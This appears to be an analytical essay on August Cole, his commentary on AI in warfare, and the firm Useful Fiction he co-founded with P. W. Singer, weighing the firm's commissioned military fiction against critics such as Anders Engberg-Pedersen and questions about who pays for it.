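At PRIO, the institute in Oslo, Cole joined *Warring with Machines*, a project on the ethics of military AI. *August Cole*, the institute's profile, lists him as a research associate and says he will work with Greg Reichberg and George Lucas on military strategy and relations with stakeholders. Other biographies say that he leads the project's strategy team. The profile is undated, but it mentions *Burn-In*, which puts it around 2020 or later. It also names SparkCognition, an AI company, as a current client. Consulting for the company while helping to advise on the ethics of military AI was a possible conflict of interest, though PRIO disclosed it.

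Cole is an associate fellow in the cyber and technology group at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London. His page there, *August Cole*, mentions work on AI futures and ethics for governments, companies and other organizations. He seems to have joined after appearing on RUSI's podcast, since the podcast page doesn't list the fellowship.

Cole still holds this post and the nonresident senior fellowship at the Atlantic Council. Defense One Radio (2026) listed both in February 2026 and described his subject at RUSI as AI and future warfare. He is also a senior advisor on emerging technology at the Irregular Warfare Initiative, according to *August Cole*, an undated profile on its site. It is unclear whether he still works with PRIO.

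### What Cole says about AI in war

In June 2016 Cole wrote "From Strategy to Execution: Accelerating the Third Offset" for War on the Rocks, a national security website. The third offset was the plan Work was promoting, which centered on AI and autonomous machines. The title suggests Cole wanted the Pentagon to move faster.

Nine years later, in a joint 2025 interview, he and Singer warned against overconfidence in AI. They compared many AI enthusiasts to the 1990s believers in a "revolution in military affairs", the idea that sensors, computer networks and precision weapons would transform war. Some of those believers expected commanders to see almost everything on the battlefield, and Singer and Cole heard the same promise in talk of AI "lifting the fog of war". They objected that AI systems have built-in flaws in the quality of their data, the conclusions they draw and how they share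 information, and that adversaries are already developing ways to exploit those flaws.

They still took AI seriously, and said in the same interview that America's enemies had learned to turn its most prized weapons into "prey", partly through new uses of AI and data. They object to commanders who expect AI to remove uncertainty for their own side and forget that the enemy will be attacking that AI.

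On Building the Base, Cole said AI was absorbing "a lot of oxygen and capital for good reason", but that synthetic biology and quantum technology also had great potential and got little notice. He worried most that an adversary would combine several technologies, or use quantum devices to improve its sensors or cyberattacks, and leave the United States no time to catch up. He compared this to the defeat of France in 1940, which had spent the money and built the defenses but lost to an enemy that had combined radios and aircraft in a new way. He also asked for less "hand waving" about the impact of technologies like AI.

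Most of what Cole has published on the subject in 2026 is co-written fiction. In February Defense One (2026) launched "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly column of short stories by Cole and Singer. *Useful Fiction*'s list of Singer's articles includes "The Quantum Curtain", from March, so the column seems to have taken up one of Cole's neglected subjects early. *Cold comfort* (Singer and Cole, 2026) is about a Polish naval commando. *Across the line* (Singer and Cole, 2026), published on October 31, explores how Army infantry, tanks and robots might fight together.

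Cole also gave a talk of his own, which the host describes in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Ghost Fleet Redux* (2026) as a briefing on the "terrifyingly rapid realization of automated warfare". On the 2025 podcast, Cole jokingly called himself "an optimist who stares into the abyss".

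## What does the firm Useful Fiction do, and what do its critics say?

Cole and Singer founded Useful Fiction LLC in 2021, after several years of taking commissions without a company. Their earlier clients included the CIA, the Norwegian Army, NATO's Innovation Hub and the video-game company Ubisoft, according to *Proven Impact*, a page on the firm's website. Both men are managing partners of the firm.

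The firm sells short stories written to order, storylines for war games, graphic novellas and other artwork, speeches and briefings. It also runs workshops and "mentored projects", in which it spends months training a client's staff to write such stories. Useful Fiction's *Full Content for LLMs*, a summary of the website for AI systems to read, names the US armed services, NATO, allied defense ministries, intelligence agencies, large weapons makers and technology companies as clients. The summary isn't entirely reliable, since it credits the US Army with commissioning an anthology called *Stories from Tomorrow*, while Singer's own list of articles attributes two stories from that collection to Dstl, the British defense ministry's laboratory.

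The firm's team page lists about 30 other people. They include Ken Liu and Madeline Ashby, who had already written for Cole's Atlantic Council anthology; Admiral John Richardson, who led the US Navy from 2015 to 2019; and Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who wrote one of the novels that Jacobsen reviewed alongside *Ghost Fleet*. The page also lists illustrators, a sound designer, game and film writers, and a specialist in federal procurement.

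At an Air Force workshop, students talked with the authors, met Hollywood executives and did writing exercises, according to the program's director. Cole told Building the Base that people with very demanding military jobs sometimes say the writing is the hardest thing they have ever done, and that he tells them it isn't.

### Who coined the terms

Cole probably coined the term FICINT. Wikipedia's *FicInt* traces it to a hashtag he used on Twitter in 2015, the year *Ghost Fleet* came out. Jacobsen credits both Cole and P. W. Singer. IFLScience's *UK Government Employs Science Fiction Writers* also gives 2015 and credits Cole alone, but the term it credits him with could be either FICINT or "useful fictions".

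The origin of "useful fiction" is harder to date. Singer and Cole said in 2025 that they had used the name for their method when they began the novel in 2012, but in 2020 they said the project began in 2013. Cole was certainly using the phrase in public by the time of *Burn-In*, since Voyles, in *“Useful Fiction” Could Help Us Shape the Future*, mentions hearing him discuss it at an event for the book. The firm now puts a trademark sign after both "useful fiction" and "ficint", although other people had already adopted the terms. A 2020 Royal Air Force anthology, for example, printed a dictionary-style entry for "ficint".

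### The case for the method

The founders, Cole and Singer, set out their case in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, published in the fall of 2020 in a journal on future conflict from Queen's University in Canada. They argue first that a story can explain a subject to readers with no background in it. Their example is "Automated Valor" (2018), which Cole wrote for the British Army. It is set about 20 years ahead and begins with a 24-year-old driving an armored vehicle under attack. Readers learn along the way that Britain has rewritten its rules on citizenship, that China and European countries are in conflict in Africa, and that NATO may be finished.

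They also argue that emotion leads people to act more than understanding does, and that people share stories with each other. They joke that nobody recommends a gripping PowerPoint to read by the pool. They compare the method to hiding spinach in a child's fruit smoothie, with research as the spinach and policymakers as the children.

Many of the article's rules come from the novels, including those on real technology and documented research. A story must take place in the real world, with people who behave realistically, and plans must go wrong. It should be set no more than a generation or two away, because nobody can say anything sensible about technology or politics beyond that. Writers must also have a story. Someone once approached Cole and Singer about a *Ghost Fleet* for health care policy but could not say who the characters were, and the project went no further.

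Cole and Singer cite a 2017 article by J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave in *International Studies Quarterly*, an academic journal, as evidence that stories persuade. Daniel and Musgrave thought *Ghost Fleet* "may be more effective at converting readers than conventionally presented arguments". Their view is useful support because they are outside scholars, though they say only "may". It is also a reason for caution, because a persuasive story will convert readers to a bad forecast as easily as to a good one.

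The comparison with HUMINT is less convincing, because spies and intercepted messages bring an analyst new information, while fiction can only rearrange what its writers have already gathered. Rearranging it may still show them a connection they had missed.

The article is also vague about what would count as failure. Cole and Singer write that a story can sometimes be "an act of prediction", and that its value may lie in what it prevents. By those standards, a story could be credited with predicting a disaster that happens or with helping to prevent one that doesn't.

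### From a client's problem to a story

The best-documented commissioned work came before the firm existed. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group assigned to propose a new US cybersecurity strategy, had produced a 182-page report. Its members worried that officials would ignore it until it was too late, as they had ignored the long studies of terrorism written before September 11, 2001.

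Cole and Singer therefore wrote "A Warning From Tomorrow", which opened the commission's report in March 2020 in place of the usual preface. In it, a congressional staffer has to draft legislation after a massive series of cyberattacks on Washington. The commission needed to reach Congress, so many of its intended readers did this job or employed people who did. The policies meant to prevent such attacks came right after the story.

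Representative Mike Gallagher, a co-chairman of the commission, later said it had wanted readers to understand "the potential consequences of inaction", and the story suited that purpose well. It is also structured like a sales pitch, with a frightening scenario followed by a remedy, but here the remedy filled a long report that anyone could check.

One of the firm's first clients was MARSOC, the command that trains and equips the Marine Raiders, the Marine Corps' special operations troops. "Safe Harbor", a story for the command, is dated January 2022, and in 2025 Cole said such work had gone on for about four years. He said the stories show teams a setting where they may have to operate, and how the operating concepts the Raiders have developed "can help them thrive in it".

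Cole and Singer also reimagined *Strange Defeat*, Marc Bloch's book about the collapse of France in 1940, for the French defense ministry. Bloch was a historian who joined the Resistance and was killed by the Gestapo. On the podcast, Cole said little about the plot of their version. He mentioned it while comparing America's position with that of France, and said that the French command had almost come to expect victory. The commission was bolder than MARSOC's because the ministry was paying for a reminder of how its own predecessors had failed.

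### A novel based on a field manual

The firm's longest known work is *Task Force Talon: A Novel of the Army's Next Fight*. The Army presented it in October 2024 at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army, in a session on improving the service's professional writing. The novel is meant to teach the contents of Field Manual 3-0, the Army's guide to operations, along with lessons from recent wars and exercises.

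The hero, Major Derek Washington, joins a new unit in an unnamed allied country shortly before a large war reaches it. According to a synopsis quoted by Army Times, Washington has to learn to lead under fire in a type of war American forces have not experienced for generations. An excerpt handed out at the session included augmented-reality glasses, constant surveillance by enemy drones, and disinformation aimed at soldiers' families, some of it AI-generated video and audio. Singer told the audience that a story of change should make an organization's members its heroes "rather than victims of it".

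The reporter, Hope Hodge Seck, disclosed at the end of the article that she had worked as a consultant for Useful Fiction. The firm names her on its team page and lists the article among its media coverage.

Singer said in 2024 that publication details would follow "in coming months". In September 2025 he and Cole said they had just completed the book. They described an enemy with similar equipment and a soldier whose decisions have effects thousands of kilometers away. It is unclear whether the Army has published the book, and the firm does not include it in its list of notable works.

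The Army had a good reason to want a novel, because manuals are dull. But a novel written to teach a manual is a poor place to find out whether the manual is wrong. The book can show Major Washington making mistakes and suffering for them, but it could not show that the doctrine itself was wrong without failing its client.

The firm has continued to produce shorter work, including *Operation LOCK-IN*, in which Cole and Singer (2026) imagine special operations teams using technology that will soon be available on an irregular-warfare mission. They wrote it "in support of" US Special Operations Command and its annual convention. The command's university published it in June, with a note that the university had not modified the text and that the views were entirely the authors'.

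The monthly column in Defense One publishes the same kind of story for the general public. Its first installment, in February 2026, was about space, special operations and China's growing presence in Latin America. "Across the line", the October story about infantry, tanks and robots, deals with concerns close to the Army's in *Task Force Talon*. Defense One describes it as "this month's Useful Fiction story".

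### Do the stories change decisions?

The firm's website claims more than 50 clients, and by September 2025 the founders were claiming more than 60 partners. They also said that clients had used the method to make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise", but did not name the investments or the clients. Many people are involved in a decision of that size, so even the client could hardly know that the investment would have been rejected without a story.

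Useful Fiction publishes dozens of testimonials, some of which aren't about the firm's commissions. The screenwriter Damon Lindelof's praise for "a visionary new form of storytelling", for example, was for *Burn-In*. Workshop clients mostly report that the participants were engaged and learned something. Major General Matthew Trollinger of MARSOC is more specific, saying that the work had "already helped drive discussion" about how the command should evolve by 2040. That is a real and believable result, but none of the testimonials names a decision that a story changed, and the testimonials page cites no independent evaluation.

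Mark Jacobsen of the Air War College also endorses the firm, saying that stories with both emotional and intellectual force are more compelling than facts alone. Liptak, in *Looking for future wars*, attributes the harsh Air University review of *Ghost Fleet* to someone of the same name, so the firm is almost certainly quoting one of its critics. Jacobsen's two positions are consistent, because someone who thinks stories are unusually persuasive has good reason to want readers to question them.

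The firm's media page also lists a "Study on Useful Fiction for Canadian military", which is the founders' own article from 2020, though the listing makes it sound like an outside assessment.

The most concrete example I know of came from Jim Geurts, a host of Building the Base who used to run acquisition for US Special Operations Command. After a visit from Cole and Singer, Geurts and his colleagues wrote up a difficult problem as a narrative, turned it into a graphic novel and put the pages on a wall. People began taking pages down, saying the job would go three times as fast without those steps. Geurts called it by far the quickest way to bring together the person with the problem and the people who could solve it. He is a friendly source and did not say what the problem was, but he describes from his own team's experience how the method helped, which the testimonials rarely do.

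### Engberg-Pedersen's objection

Anders Engberg-Pedersen, a professor of comparative literature in Denmark, has made the broadest criticism of Cole and Singer. The blog post *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022) translates part of his interview about them with the Danish newspaper Politiken. He thought *Ghost Fleet* was a terrible novel, yet almost every military institution had wanted to hear from Cole and Singer. He compared it to an older work that portrayed the French as the ultimate enemy and was closer to propaganda than literature. His main complaint was that such a novel helps create a picture of a threat, which people who want more money for rearmament can use.

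The blogger added that the method was hardly new. From 1871 until the First World War, British readers bought many novels about foreign invasions. George Chesney, an army engineer, started the fashion with *The Battle of Dorking*, which he wrote because he was worried about the state of Britain's forces and his letters and articles had made no impression. Cole and Singer give a very similar reason for choosing a novel. They acknowledge earlier war fiction and say that their deliberate use of research sets theirs apart. Research may make the weapons more accurate, but a vivid fictional enemy could still influence politics more than the evidence justifies.

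Engberg-Pedersen (2023), in *The Best of All Possible Wars*, places the problem in a longer history that starts with the astrologers who advised commanders from ancient Mesopotamia to the Thirty Years' War. From 1770, Prussian inventors built increasingly realistic war games, and in the 1820s the army adopted one for training. He sees these games as the foundation of today's virtual battlefields. He argues that armed forces have taken art's power to invent worlds and used it for violence. In his view, they have also borrowed art's prestige, with talk of creativity and genius that makes war sound noble and leaves out the suffering. He points out that Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist whom modern officers like to quote, tried comparing war to art and then rejected the comparison.

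One of the essay's arguments could apply to Cole and Singer, though it does not mention them. Engberg-Pedersen writes that military simulations try to turn an open future into "a mere repetition" of one someone has already designed. Soldiers who repeatedly rehearse one kind of war may come to treat it as the war that will happen. The firm's stories for MARSOC and the Army carry some of this risk because they start from the client's own concepts. The Solarium and French projects carry less because both are about unprepared institutions.

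*The National Security Novel* (2025), Engberg-Pedersen's article in *Critical Inquiry*, is directly about Cole and Singer. He describes the "securitization" of literature, borrowing a term for how people come to treat a subject as a security matter. He argues that the two men are trying to develop a new genre that combines research and threat scenarios with the emotional appeal of fiction, and that this has gradually merged literature with policy and military strategy.

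Cole and Singer do not seem to have answered Engberg-Pedersen directly. When the column began, Singer said that its stories "are not predictions, but tools for better thinking about today and tomorrow." That is a reasonable answer to a complaint that a forecast was wrong, though it is more modest than the 2020 article. It doesn't meet Engberg-Pedersen's objection, because he is worried about using literature as a tool at all. They came closest when the Chinese officer accused them of justifying an American buildup and they replied that the war in the novel goes badly for the United States. Chesney could have given a similar reply, but a story of defeat is a very good argument for rearming.

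The founders' own words support Engberg-Pedersen on the question of money. They list "justifying the next budget" among the tasks that every organization faces and FICINT can help with, and they present the billion-dollar approvals as a success. He would presumably accept their description but object to the result. I think he is right that this is advocacy. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the threat is real and the investment sensible, which neither a literary critic nor a novelist can settle.

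### Who pays

Useful Fiction's clients include the military and weapons makers, which would have a part in the wars its stories describe. Cole's earlier reporting on Lockheed Martin's F-35 program displeased the company. The testimonials for Useful Fiction's events now include one from a Lockheed Martin communications manager, who called the work "fantastic and compelling."

Useful Fiction states openly on its team page that "customer goals, experiences, and audiences determine the best narrative". Any consulting firm might say the same, and a client may well pay for bad news, as the French ministry did. But a military service is unlikely to commission a story in which it has no future, or in which diplomats prevent the war and nobody needs the new equipment. Even if the writers are completely honest, the collection will lean toward wars that the clients expect to fight. Outsiders can't measure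 how far it leans because some of the work is internal, according to Cole.

Payment matters less when readers know about it. Readers of *Task Force Talon* will see that the Army is teaching its own doctrine. The column is harder to judge because it appears on a news site that also covers the firm's clients. Defense One said in its announcement that the column grew out of the authors' work with military organizations and named Useful Fiction as their company. It did not say whether those clients would have any part in choosing the subjects.
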